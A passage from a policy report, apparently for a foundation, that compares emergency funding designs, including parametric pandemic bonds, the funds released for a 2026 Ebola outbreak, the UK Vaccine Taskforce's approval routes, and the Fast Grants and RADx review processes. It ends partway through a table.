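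The World Bank did not renew the insurance after the bonds matured in July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021.

### Why investors need fixed rules, and why fixed rules pay late

An investor in a catastrophe bond loses money when the bond's trigger is met. If the World Bank could trigger the loss by declaring that an outbreak looked serious, the investor would depend on the judgement of the organisation that wanted the money. Few people would invest on those terms without much higher interest. Meenan says investors require an objective and legally binding description of when they lose their money. In practice, this description uses counts that a third party publishes and neither side controls.

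Counts of cases and deaths lag behind an epidemic. A patient falls ill days after infection, goes to a clinic, gives a sample and waits for a laboratory result before the health ministry reports the case. Deaths are reported later still. Early counts are also erratic, and a growth rate based on two weeks of poor data could set off the trigger by mistake. The designers therefore made the formula wait for more data, which Meenan thinks is probably why they chose 12 weeks. He also points out that if reported cases had followed a slightly different path, the trigger could easily have failed to fire for COVID-19 at all.

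Poor countries face a further problem, because a country that tests few people reports few cases. The World Bank stressed that its poorest member countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the insurance was triggered, apparently to show that the money had come early. Meenan replies that these cases came from 59 countries, so there had been clear signs of a multi-country crisis well before then.

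The 2026 outbreak gives a rough test of how such rules would work on a different disease, if a fund had used the coronavirus conditions. When the WHO declared the emergency, there were eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases, 80 suspected deaths in Congo and one death in Uganda, according to WHO (2026). Laboratories had confirmed about 3% of cases, but the rule requires 20%. By late June UNICEF was reporting 277 deaths in Congo, enough to meet the rule on total deaths, but only two in Uganda, where the rule would have required 20. The required 12 weeks would have ended in late July at the earliest. In the actual response, people using their judgement released money within days, based on a laboratory result and a cluster of deaths among health workers.

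Better surveillance would help any kind of trigger, because no trigger can respond to an outbreak that nobody has noticed. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation that works in eastern Congo, had cut its health work in Ituri, the province where the outbreak began, from five areas to two after losing American funding. Weaker surveillance contributed to the outbreak's rapid growth, according to IRC (2026). The WHO received the first alert on 5 May, and a laboratory identified the virus on 15 May (WHO, *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak*, 2026).

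A foundation that sets aside its own money has no investors to protect, so it needs fixed rules for releasing the money only if it worries that its own people will hesitate or release it for the wrong things.

### Funds that people release

Four international funds used judgement to release money for the 2026 outbreak. The amounts are upper limits.

| Fund | Who decides | Approved for Ebola in 2026 | Days after the WHO's declaration |
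|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Contingency Fund for Emergencies | The WHO's Director-General | $3.4 million | 2 |
| UN Central Emergency Response Fund | The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator | $60 million | 5 |
| Gavi's First Response Fund | The chief executive, up to $50 million | $50 million | 12 |
| Pandemic Fund | The governing board | $220.6 million | 12 |

**WHO Contingency Fund.** Governments created this fund in 2015, after the failures in West Africa, with a target of $100 million. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* promises a response "often in 24 hours or less", and the fund comes close to that. WHO released $500,000 on 4 September 2025, the day Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in Kasai province. In 2026 it had released another $500,000 by the day the emergency was declared, two days after the laboratory result. The $3.4 million allocation followed on 19 May.

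The sums are small, however. In 2025 the fund released nearly $30 million for 24 emergencies, an average of about $1.25 million. WHO reports that donors had paid in only $5.9 million in 2026 by 18 May, and the Ebola allocation equalled more than half that amount. A fund that spends quickly needs donors to refill it, and they are slowest to do so between emergencies.

The **UN Central Emergency Response Fund** covers wars, droughts and floods as well as epidemics. Its target is $1 billion a year, which donors usually miss by a wide margin. One official, the coordinator, can decide to release money. Five days after the WHO's declaration, the coordinator, Tom Fletcher, wrote, "I am allocating up to $60 million" (Nairametrics, 2026). The agencies then still had to receive the money and spend it.

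Fletcher also approved $8 million for Burundi and South Sudan to prepare for Ebola when Burundi had reported no cases, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN releases $8 million for Ebola readiness in South Sudan, Burundi*. The World Bank's old facility could not have funded this, because its rules excluded preparation and neighbouring countries the outbreak had not reached.

**Gavi's First Response Fund.** Gavi is an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Its *Day Zero Financing Facility* (2024) describes a fund of up to $500 million, which donors fill in advance. Gavi expects to make a first payment within five days for amounts below $50 million, while larger sums need the board's approval. The fund has a mixed trigger, which combines fixed conditions with a judgement. The WHO must first have declared an international emergency or placed the outbreak in the top two of its three internal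 grades. Gavi must also have no existing programme for the disease. Staff then assess how dangerous the disease is and whether vaccines could help. At least 80% of the money is reserved for international emergencies.

Gavi has been slower than it hoped. The WHO declared an emergency over mpox in August 2024, and Gavi first used the fund about five weeks later, to buy vaccine. In 2026 it took 12 days to approve $50 million for Ebola, the most its chief executive could approve alone, according to Gavi (2026). Gavi said it would release $10 million of this immediately to protect health workers and keep routine vaccinations going. By 24 November it had committed or paid $6 million, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026).

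The other $40 million was for vaccines, and Gavi signed a purchase commitment only in November. This delay may have done less harm than it seems, because there was nothing to buy in May. One of the two leading candidates had no doses ready for trials, and the other had no animal or human data. The slow release of the $10 million is harder to excuse, because health workers already needed protection.

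**Pandemic Fund.** The World Bank hosts this fund, which mainly helps countries prepare for epidemics. In September 2024, the month after the mpox declaration, its board approved about $129 million for ten countries on a fast track. In 2026 the board held a special meeting and activated emergency procedures. The total of $220.6 million was the largest of the four, but $175.7 million of it was already in existing projects, and countries could now redirect it to Ebola, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). The remaining $44.9 million came from approving other projects early. Countries had to request the money.

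Redirecting money can be very quick, because the recipient has already passed the checks and may already have the cash. A foundation could easily do this by adding a clause to its ordinary grants that lets the grantee switch to emergency work with the foundation's agreement. The World Bank has similar clauses in many of its loans, and in 2020 they provided money quickly to countries that already had them. The evaluators report concern that nobody had promised to replace the diverted money. A country that spends its laboratory budget on a current outbreak may be slower to detect the next one.

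Together the four funds approved about $334 million within 12 days of the declaration, far more than anyone had released by that point in 2014. Without the redirected money and the $40 million for vaccines, about $118 million remains for immediate work. The outbreak went on to kill more than 5,700 people, and nobody knows how many would have died without the early money. A quicker trigger in 2026 could have saved Gavi at most 12 days, while the payments that followed took months.

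### Choosing a trigger

The three types of trigger fail in different ways:

| | Parametric | Discretionary | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Few if the thresholds are high | Depend on how cautious the decision-makers are | Fewest if the fixed condition and the judgement must both be met |
| Missed emergencies | Those that do not fit the formula, such as Ebola in a single country | Those that decision-makers overlook or prefer to avoid | Most if both must be met, fewest if either is enough |
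| Delay | Weeks or months while the counts build up | Hours to weeks | The slower of the two if both must be met |
| Gaming | Governments can shape the reported counts | Applicants and donors can lobby | Harder if both must be met |

A mixed trigger can release money only when the formula and the committee agree, as Gavi's does, or when either one finds an emergency. Suppose that each detects 80% of real emergencies and reacts to 10% of harmless outbreaks, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring both would release money in 64% of emergencies and 1% of harmless outbreaks, while requiring only one would release it in 96% of emergencies and 19% of harmless outbreaks. In practice, the results would be closer together, because formulas and committees rely on the same surveillance and so make some of the same mistakes.

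The better arrangement depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a first payment of $5 million is wasted if the outbreak fades away, but prevents $50 million of harm beyond its own cost if the outbreak is serious. The payment is then worth making whenever the chance of a serious outbreak is above about 9%, where the expected loss equals the expected gain. That chance can reach 9% long before the outbreak has killed 250 people. This does not justify releasing the whole fund at 9%, because the money would not be there for a worse emergency.

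Judging by its own figures, Gavi could afford false alarms. Its staff found that five emergencies in the previous five years could have qualified for its fund: COVID-19, dengue, mpox, Marburg and the Sudan species of Ebola. If Gavi had paid $5 million for each of the four smaller ones, it would have spent $20 million, or 4% of the fund, and some of that money would have done good anyway.

A mixed trigger can't release money until its fixed condition is met. In 2014, a fund that waited for the WHO to declare Ebola an international emergency would have paid nothing until August. That declaration depends on judgement, and governments that fear for their trade and tourism have reason to argue against it. Gavi reduces this problem by also accepting the WHO's internal grades, which don't require a formal declaration, though at most 20% of the fund can go to such cases.

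A parametric trigger is probably at greater risk from governments that test too little or report too late, because an outbreak scares off travellers and buyers, than from governments that exaggerate deaths to qualify for a payout. A payout for early reporting might reduce that risk. Under a discretionary trigger, the pressure falls on the people who decide. In the World Bank's facility, only the three donor governments, Australia, Germany and Japan, could vote on how to use the money. Haiti and Liberia had seats on the committee but no vote.

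Discretion also makes inaction easy to hide, because an official who decides not to release a discretionary fund may leave no written record of that decision. Anyone can read a parametric trigger's thresholds and see why it did not release money, which allowed Summers and Jonas to criticize the World Bank's design.

The best arrangement for a foundation is probably to let either a named person or a low public threshold release a small first payment. The named person could release it at any time by writing down the reasons. Meeting the threshold, such as a laboratory confirmation of a dangerous virus, would release it automatically unless that person refused in writing. Releasing the rest of the fund would need a further decision by people with more authority. If no agreed measurement exists, as for most AI emergencies, the foundation has to rely on the named person.

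The foundation should also decide in advance where the first payment goes. *The future of pandemic financing*, Scott's paper, also for the Centre for Disaster Protection, argues that a trigger should start an agreed plan of action as well as a payment. She gives the example of African Risk Capacity, an African Union drought insurance scheme, which won't sell a country a policy until a technical committee has reviewed its plan for spending the payout. The World Bank instead covered all 76 of the poorest countries without requiring each to have a plan first. A foundation with a few likely grantees can more easily do what African Risk Capacity does. It can agree a budget with each and settle the paperwork beforehand, so that only the decision to pay remains.

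## Who may approve the money

A foundation that has set aside money and planned its grants can still lose weeks because nobody with the power to commit the money is available. Boards deal with this through delegated authority, which means giving named people written permission to approve spending up to a limit. A board must decide how much each person may approve, how many people must agree, whether they approve a whole programme or every deal in it, and who can stop a decision. The British government changed most of these arrangements in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines and left an unusually detailed record.

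### Limits and vetoes

A spending limit should cover everything a person approves for one recipient. Otherwise, somebody in a hurry could split a $30 million grant into three of $10 million. A limit can also influence how much people ask for. Gavi's Ebola award in 2026 equaled the most its chief executive could approve alone. That may be a coincidence, but staff have a reason to request the largest sum that avoids a board meeting.

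Adding approvers is less safe than it seems. In the earlier example, a $10 million grant has a 70% chance of being good, and a good project is worth $30 million more than it costs. Suppose each approver independently objects to half of bad projects and 5% of good ones. The last two columns show how much better or worse the funder does on average than if it paid without review, before counting delay.

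| Who can stop the grant | Bad projects stopped | Good projects stopped | Gain if a bad project only wastes money | Gain if it also does $20m of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 50% | 5% | $0.45m | $3.45m |
| Either of two approvers | 75% | 10% | $0.20m | $4.70m |
| Any of four approvers | 94% | 19% | −$1.08m | $4.54m |
| Two approvers, if both object | 25% | 0.25% | $0.70m | $2.20m |

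If the only danger is wasted money, a second veto makes things slightly worse, and four vetoes are worse than no review at all. With two approvers, the funder does best in that case to go ahead unless both object. If a bad project could hurt people, the second veto is worth having. A board might therefore let very few people block a grant as poor value, but let more people block it as unsafe. Real approvers share blind spots and talk to each other, so extra vetoes will stop fewer projects than the table implies.

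Approvers, like reviewers, take less time if they meet than if they pass a proposal from one to the next. But meeting helps only if each approver has the authority to commit their own part of the organisation. Otherwise they have to go back and ask for permission, and the meeting adds a step.

### How the UK Vaccine Taskforce got its approvals

The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because it doubted that civil servants alone knew enough to secure vaccines quickly. The taskforce sat inside the business department and combined civil servants with academics and people from the drug industry. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, became its chair in May and reported directly to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. She had no authority to spend money; her steering group recommended deals and ministers decided on them.

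The taskforce first needed approval for the programme as a whole. In June 2020 the department asked the Treasury for up to £5.2 billion to buy as many as 12 vaccines, with an option on two more, and to pay for manufacturing, trials and staff. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce put each vaccine's chance of proving safe and effective at 5% to 10%. An official judging each purchase separately would therefore have expected almost every one to fail.

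The purchases looked much better as a group than individually. If 12 vaccines each have a 10% chance of working and their results are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is about 72%. At 5% each, it is about 46%. The department's own estimate, which also covered delivering a vaccine on schedule and getting it into use, ranged from 26% to 77%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). Approving the programme meant accepting that most purchases would probably fail, so nobody had to defend each failure as a separate mistake.

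The budget was partly a guess. The department estimated the programme's benefits at between £11 billion and £231 billion, and it expected each vaccine to cost £294 million on average, which turned out to be too low. In November it raised its request to £6.1 billion and cut the maximum number of vaccines to nine. The Treasury had let the department move money between uses. When AstraZeneca took on much of the early manufacturing of Oxford University's vaccine, for example, the department could spend the money it had set aside for this on other things, including vaccine contracts.

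The UK government says the Treasury approved the £5.2 billion in July 2020, but the National Audit Office and Bingham say September. In her written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Bingham called the approval too slow but said it did not hold up the work. The taskforce already had permission to proceed and needed formal consent only for binding contracts. If September is right, ministers had committed the country to 100 million doses from AstraZeneca, in a contract signed on 28 August, before the Treasury approved the programme.

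Approval of the programme did not replace approval of each deal. The government shortened the route that a deal had to take:

| | Normal route | Taskforce route |
|---|---|---|
| A director general (a senior civil servant) alone | Up to £20m | Up to £50m |
| Officials, then the relevant ministers | Up to £70m, through the department's investment committee | Up to £150m, through a new Investment Panel |
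| Largest investments | Investment committee, Treasury and relevant ministers | Investment committee, then a new Ministerial Panel |
| Cabinet Office must also approve commercial deals | Above £10m | Above £50m |
| Time the investment committee takes | Four weeks | Seven to nine days |

(The government's review says that the ministers considered manufacturing projects above £70 million, which was the department's limit until the Treasury raised it in September.)

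Both new panels brought together people who would otherwise have approved a deal one after another. The Investment Panel consisted of senior officials, and those from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office could approve spending for their departments. By 8 December 2020 it had met three times and considered proposals worth £165 million. The Ministerial Panel consisted of the business secretary, the health secretary, the chief secretary to the Treasury and a Cabinet Office minister. By the same date it had met six times and approved all five vaccine contracts signed so far, which the government expected to cost £2.9 billion.

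Before a vaccine deal reached the ministers, it went to the department's accounting officer, its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. An accounting officer who thinks a payment is improper or poor value can refuse to make it unless a minister orders it in writing, and that order normally becomes public. A foundation could copy this by letting its finance director block an emergency grant unless the chair of the board overrules the objection in writing.

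The Treasury also kept a veto over anything novel or contentious, whatever the cost. It did not approve a further £300 million that the department wanted for manufacturing antibody treatments. Bingham later told the Inquiry that the taskforce had failed to make antibodies available to people whom vaccines could not protect. It isn't clear that the £300 million would have changed this.

### What the auditors found

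The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, described the faster approvals without objecting to them. It noted that every proposal still needed a full business case and a full assessment by the accounting officer. It did not judge whether the vaccines were good value.

It found more to question in how the taskforce worked. The reports on candidate vaccines used no common scoring system, which made it harder to see why the taskforce had preferred one to another. Officials answered that ministers were deciding on each vaccine as information arrived and could not compare them all at once. The official responsible for the taskforce's performance took up the post in June 2020, but the government did not agree what that responsibility covered until November, when it had already signed most of the contracts. An emergency funder should define the responsible person's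 duties on the first day, because this takes an hour and nobody can fairly reconstruct afterwards what those duties were.

The auditors also found that the senior boards lacked people who knew how to run a vaccination campaign. Public Health England, which stores and distributes vaccines, complained that after a reorganisation in June the taskforce's boards lacked this experience. Neither it nor the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which gives the injections, had regular senior representation on the programme board until September. By August the health department, the NHS and Public Health England had each set up a separate board to plan the campaign.

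The NHS said that the taskforce had consulted it regularly. Bingham complained that from May onwards the Cabinet Office kept inviting her senior colleagues to meetings about the roll-out before they had decided which vaccines to buy. But the choice of vaccine determined much of the later work. Pfizer's had to stay below −60°C and came in packs of 975 doses, which staff had to use within five days of thawing. Vaccination still began six days after the regulator approved it, so the omission caused no obvious delay. A funder can easily avoid the problem by inviting the people who will carry out a project to the meetings, without giving them a veto.

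The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, a government body that examines large projects, reviewed the taskforce more favourably. In November 2020 it concluded that the taskforce's success was "founded on expertise and agility".

### Appointing an outsider without a competition

Bingham's appointment was irregular. On 5 May 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked her on Johnson's behalf to chair the taskforce, and she accepted the next day. In her written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she says she understood that officials had considered a list of names, but that there was no formal open selection. She had been at university with Johnson, and her mother's cousin was married to Johnson's sister. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister. She told the Inquiry she would not describe her relationship with Johnson as very close.

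Bingham accepted on conditions, which she explained in oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (*21 January 2025*, 2025). She wanted a direct line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget, quick decisions and a term of only six months, which she served unpaid. The business and health departments were at odds, and she expected ministers and officials to interfere. She said the direct line had been "worth its weight in gold". It also meant that she was accountable to neither department, although the business secretary still answered to Parliament for the taskforce's work.

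The main argument for using outsiders is that civil servants did not know the industry. Before Bingham arrived, officials had hired a management consultancy to survey and recommend vaccines. She says it had no specialist knowledge of them. She moved the work to a team led by Clive Dix, an experienced biotechnology executive. Civil servants still negotiated the contracts, wrote the business cases and managed the projects. Bingham agreed at the Inquiry that the taskforce had needed both groups.

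Personal contacts made recruitment very fast. Dix offered to help on the day Bingham accepted the post. He had known her for more than 15 years, and she had backed him to lead two companies, according to his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. He then recruited other people with good connections in the industry. Hiring this way can take days instead of months, but it misses equally able people the team has never met. The recruits may also own shares in the companies they assess, or hope to work for them later.

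The government took financial conflicts seriously. An official examined Bingham's business interests, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. She left several boards, and her firm agreed that none of its funds would invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was chair. An investment trust that the firm managed stopped trading in vaccine shares in 2020 and for a year after she left, which hurt its performance because those shares were rising sharply. By December 2020, 38 people in a taskforce of about 200 full-time posts had registered at least one conflict of interest. This count does not show whether the conflicts affected any decisions. Bingham said that, as far as she knew, no member was involved with a COVID-19 vaccine company.

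These conflict-of-interest rules work better for investments than for friendships, because an expert can sell shares or sit out a decision but can't undo a long acquaintance with the prime minister. The usual protection is an open competition, but there was no time for a normal one in May 2020. The government could still have asked someone with no ties to the candidates to choose from the list, and published the reasons for the choice.

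Separating recommendation from approval gave some protection. If Bingham or Dix had favoured a friend's company, they would still have had to persuade the accounting officer and four ministers. This check was limited because none of the approvers was a vaccine specialist and the standard business case had no section on the science, an omission Bingham criticised. A funder in the same position could ask one outside scientist, whom the recommending team did not choose, to read the technical case before the approvers meet.

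The Inquiry published its report on vaccines in April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, its chair, Hallett, praised the taskforce's "excellent work" and wanted plans for the next pandemic to include setting up specialist taskforces rapidly. She also recommended a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations. The government could recruit the panel's members openly and examine their interests before it needed them, which would help with the problem of hurried appointments. But Hallett did not endorse the use of personal connections in general. In July 2026 she called the government's priority lane for would-be suppliers of protective equipment "misguided", according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026).

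### Operation Warp Speed

The United States put its health and defence departments jointly in charge of Operation Warp Speed, which it announced on 15 May 2020. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, was the programme's chief adviser, and an army general, Gustave Perna, was its chief operating officer.

The military provided practical help as well as authority. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in early 2021 that the Army Corps of Engineers was overseeing construction to expand vaccine factories. The programme had also asked for 16 defence staff to do quality control at two manufacturing sites. Few foundations could provide similar help, but a funder can ask whether a grantee needs anything besides money.

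The programme made several of its largest purchases through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The exemption lets officials negotiate terms case by case, which suits companies that don't normally sell to the government. It also removes standard protections for the taxpayer unless the negotiators write them into the contract. The British taskforce also negotiated each contract individually, but it kept the standard business case.

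The Americans were more relaxed about conflicts of interest. Slaoui worked as a contractor for a fee of one dollar, so the disclosure and divestment rules for federal employees did not apply to him. He left the board of Moderna, a vaccine developer that the programme was funding, and sold his holdings in it. He kept his shares in GSK, which later won a contract jointly with Sanofi, and promised to give away any gain on the shares.

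Neither approval structure seems to have been clearly faster. According to the UK government, Britain reached terms with AstraZeneca on 17 May 2020 and the United States did so on 20 May. Britain reached terms with Pfizer on 20 July and the United States on 22 July. The Americans reached a deal with Moderna on 11 August, about three months before the British. Both programmes had strong political backing, ample money and permission to spend it before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and these may have mattered more than who sat on the approval panels.

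### What saved time and which checks survived

The quicker investment committee saved about three weeks per decision, which was useful but a small part of the total time. Britain took 103 days to get from outline terms with AstraZeneca to a binding contract, and it agreed terms with Pfizer in July but signed in October. Approval took up little of that time, much as it does in an ordinary foundation.

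Signing non-binding terms first probably helped more. The taskforce could claim a place in the queue without waiting for formal approval, and officials could write the business case while lawyers negotiated the contract. A foundation can do the same by sending a letter of intent that lets a grantee start hiring, as long as the foundation states plainly in the letter what it has not yet promised.

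Non-binding terms can also make a buyer look faster than it was. The government's review compares Britain's Pfizer deal of 20 July with the European Union's of 11 November, which puts Britain almost four months ahead. If the European date refers to a binding contract, it should be compared with Britain's binding contract in October, which puts Britain only a few weeks ahead.

The higher spending limits did little to speed up the vaccine purchases. By the time the Treasury raised the department's limit in September, the taskforce had already agreed terms for at least five of its seven vaccines, and ministers approved every vaccine contract anyway. The higher limits mainly helped with smaller investments. Putting the four ministers in one meeting helped more with the largest decisions. A foundation's equivalent is a small board committee that can meet at a few hours' notice and has the power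 to commit the money.

The business case, the accounting officer's assessment, the ministers' approval and the outside audit all remained in place. The National Audit Office proposed its investigation in July 2020, before the taskforce had signed any contracts. Bingham objected, and the auditors started a month later. In January 2021 she wrote to the head of the National Audit Office that the work had obstructed and distracted the taskforce at a crucial time, and that the auditors lacked specialist skills. She would have preferred them to start in November or later.

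She had a point about timing, since auditors who arrive during negotiations take up the time of the few people who can negotiate. But an audit that starts months later depends on records that busy people may not have kept. A funder could require a short note of each decision on the day it is made and leave the interviews until the rush is over.

In June 2020 Bingham also asked Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK, to review the taskforce's strategy and team, because she felt the taskforce needed protection from critics inside the government. He finished in July and praised it highly, and in 2021 he became its chair. A reviewer whom the chair has picked to answer her critics is not much of a check on her, though Sykes may well have been right. The National Audit Office, by contrast, chose its own subject and questions, and published its findings while the taskforce was still buying vaccines.

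## Reviewing many proposals in days

The Vaccine Taskforce had about 200 full-time posts and chose seven vaccines. Fast Grants, a private American programme for COVID-19 research, had 20 part-time reviewers and received more than 6,000 applications. It promised its first applicants an answer within 48 hours and made over 260 grants totalling more than $50 million.

### How Fast Grants worked

*How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023) traces the programme to a March 2020 call between Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe. Leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could use their existing grants to study the new disease. Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, joined as a third founder, and the programme opened on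 7 April, about ten days after they had the idea.

Cowen announced the terms on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020). Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, with more than $10 million available in total. The application form took less than half an hour to complete. Applicants had to run their own laboratory or research programme at an academic institution and already be working on a project that could help within six months.

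The founders expected a few hundred applications at most. According to their own account, a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 4,000 serious ones arrived within a week, with almost no spam. (An open call with such a short form might attract far more spam now that AI can write a plausible application in minutes.)

The reviewers were mostly early-career scientists from top universities and laboratories. Fast Grants built software to assign the applications and track the scores. At least three people reviewed every winning application, but they did not have to agree, because the programme was looking for projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding. If three reviewers scored one proposal 9, 4 and 4 and another 6, 6 and 6, a funder that ranks by average score would prefer the second, while Fast Grants would have leaned towards the first. The founders say they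 worried more about missing important work than about looking silly.

They estimate that each reviewer gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours in total. Across 6,000 applications, that averages four to eight minutes each, compared with 36 minutes in the streamlined Australian scheme described earlier. A few minutes may be enough to recognise a capable laboratory with an obviously useful project, but not to check its budget or earlier results.

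The panel sent its recommendations to Emergent Ventures, a programme of quick grants that Cowen had founded in 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. Mercatus was already a tax-exempt charity with a working grants programme, so it could accept donations and pay universities from the first day. It kept less than 3% for its own costs and allowed the recipients' universities at most 10% for theirs. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* attributes the speed partly to Cowen's 22 years as chairman of Mercatus. Having a founder of the programme also lead the organisation that approved its grants made approval quick but provided little independent checking.

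Recipients sent a one-paragraph update each month for six months and posted their papers publicly. They could change their plans without permission as long as the work still concerned COVID-19. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* lists the recipients who agreed to be named and the purpose of each grant, but doesn't explain why the panel chose it. Hsu is one of the recipients, and the published terms don't mention conflicts of interest. His project may have been excellent, and he may have had no part in the decision, but outsiders can't tell. Fast Grants could have settled the question by publishing a sentence about his role.

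### Where the promised speed slipped

Business Insider India (2020) reported that the programme opened on 7 April but planned no awards before 12 April, so that reviewers could calibrate their scores. Making the earliest applicants wait at least five days was probably worthwhile, because a reviewer who has seen only ten proposals doesn't know what a strong one looks like.

Borthwick (2022), in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, gives the dates for one grant. Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrician at the University of Toronto, applied on 6 April, a day before the public launch. He was approved on 16 April and received the money on 20 April. The decision took ten days instead of two, but the payment took four. Coefficient Giving's median payment time for foreign universities in 2024 was 76 days.

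By the end of the first round, Fast Grants had committed about $21 million in 127 awards, and it stopped taking applications until it could raise more money. For the second call, which opened on 12 July, it promised a decision within 14 days. The most obvious projects were already under way, and reviewers now had early results to examine. A review could now catch more of the bad projects, which, by the earlier formula, justified a longer review.

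Fast Grants also went above its $500,000 limit. In December 2021, George Mason University's *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* (2021) reported that the program had paid out more than $54 million, including nearly $4 million for work at two universities on a vaccine against every strain of the virus. Fast Grants had already funded work on the same subject at one of them, the California Institute of Technology, on a smaller scale, and Cowen said the researchers had promising initial results.

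Research was sometimes delayed even when funding came quickly. Fast Grants paid for several American trials of existing drugs, but its founders say very few took place, usually because university ethics boards were slow to approve them. A funder can identify such delays beforehand by asking applicants what they are waiting for besides money.

### What recipients said about their grants

In 2021 the founders surveyed the recipients. Of those who replied, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. The founders did not publish the response rate or how many recipients they surveyed.

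These answers are some evidence that the money made a difference to the people who got it, but not that it went to the right people. If Fast Grants had chosen 260 recipients at random, many of them could have said just as truthfully that their work depended on the grant. Recipients who hoped for more money also had a reason to answer favorably, and the survey left out the thousands of scientists the panel rejected.

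The founders' own conclusion is more modest than the survey's. They think some quite important work happened perhaps six months sooner, and accept that most recipients might have found money eventually. Beforehand, The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, a description for potential donors, had said the programme could save up to six to nine months.

Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that many efforts to improve science proceed "without good evidence" about whether they worked. Nosek does not oppose such experiments, and his own organisation received a Fast Grant. The founders could have learned a good deal with little work by asking a fresh panel to spend an hour on each of 100 randomly chosen applications, half of them winners, without telling the panel which had won. With three reviewers per application, that would have taken 300 hours, somewhat less than the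 original reviewing.

### SalivaDirect

The founders' favourite example is a saliva test from the Yale School of Public Health. Early in the pandemic, testing usually meant pushing a swab deep into the nose, which required trained staff and scarce swabs. The Yale team wanted people to spit into any sterile container, and laboratories to skip extracting the virus's genetic material.

According to the founders, the team could not get money in time from its own university, Yale, which had an endowment of more than $30 billion. Fast Grants provided early support. The National Basketball Association (NBA), its players' union and a family's charitable fund also paid for the work, according to a funding statement reproduced in FluTrackers' *Quick and affordable saliva based COVID 19 test developed by Yale*. Yale Daily News' *Spit and “SWISH”* describes how NBA players and staff volunteered to give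 saliva alongside their regular tests so the team could compare the two.

The team hoped to have the test ready for the public by mid-July. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 15 August 2020, 130 days after Fast Grants opened. George Mason University said in its announcement that the test might not have been possible without the grant. That is plausible, since early money can produce the results that attract other funders. But the university hosted the programme, and nobody can separate the grant's effect from that of the NBA's money and volunteers. The founders also picked this success from more than 260 grants, and they readily admit that many of those don't seem to have led to useful discoveries.

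### Objections to quick review

InfluenceWatch, which summarises press coverage from 2020, reports that critics said such hasty review overlooks young scientists and favours prominent names. The founders reply that reviewers did not score an applicant's institution. The founders had expected to find neglected work outside the famous universities, and were surprised that so many grants went to the top twenty universities. Many of those recipients had little or no other money for their projects.

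This reply shows that the winners needed the money, but not that the panel was neutral. Reviewers from top universities who have only a few minutes will naturally trust names they know. Fast Grants also approached some scientists itself, including two virologists at the University of North Carolina, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Rapid funding aids COVID-19 research by top Gillings scientists*. Both received grants. Approaching known experts is a sensible way to save time in an emergency, but it favours people with connections. To judge how much, we would need to know what share of applicants came from the top twenty universities.

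Another complaint is that donors from technology companies favour certain fields. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023) gives machine learning for neuroscience and genomics as an example of work they like. This complaint applies more to their other projects than to Fast Grants, which paid only for COVID-19 research. Its rules did favour cheap projects with quick results. The founders defended this by saying that most existing funders already supported longer-term work. That defence is good during an emergency, when delay does great harm, but it gets weaker as the emergency goes on.

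Fast Grants also relied on checks by other institutions. A university had hired each applicant, and its committees still had to approve risky experiments and trials on patients. These committees are part of the reason a panel could safely spend a few minutes on a proposal, although the founders thought many of them were needlessly slow, and some probably were.

### RADx and its staged reviews

In April 2020 the NIH began Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx), with $1.5 billion of federal money. One part, RADx Tech, looked for tests that companies could sell within months. It made much larger awards than Fast Grants, and a faulty test could mislead patients, so reviewers had to examine the technology itself.

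*RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels*, by Tessier, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), describes the process, which their organisation helped run. A panel of eight people from industry, medicine and the NIH read every application, usually within two days of its arrival. Because every member read every application, they could compare each proposal with the rest. If an application was promising but incomplete, they could ask for more information and usually looked at it again within 48 hours.

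Specialists then spent about two weeks with each promising applicant, checking the technology and improving the plan. They presented their findings to a panel of 19, which included the original eight. Applicants were not in the room, so the panel could speak frankly. The specialists had no vote, just as investigators at an ordinary foundation do not approve their own grants. The NIH made the final decision.

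A successful project first received money to validate its test and reduce technical risk. If that went well, it received more for clinical studies, FDA authorisation and manufacturing. Very advanced projects could go directly to the larger award. Fierce Biotech's *NIH picks 7 COVID-19 diagnostic tests in 'Shark Tank' competition* gives figures for the first large awards, and NIH's *RADx Tech* (2024) gives totals for all three calls for proposals.

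| | First large awards (Fierce Biotech) | By early 2021 (Tessier and colleagues) | All three calls (NIH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 650 | 703 | 1,042 |
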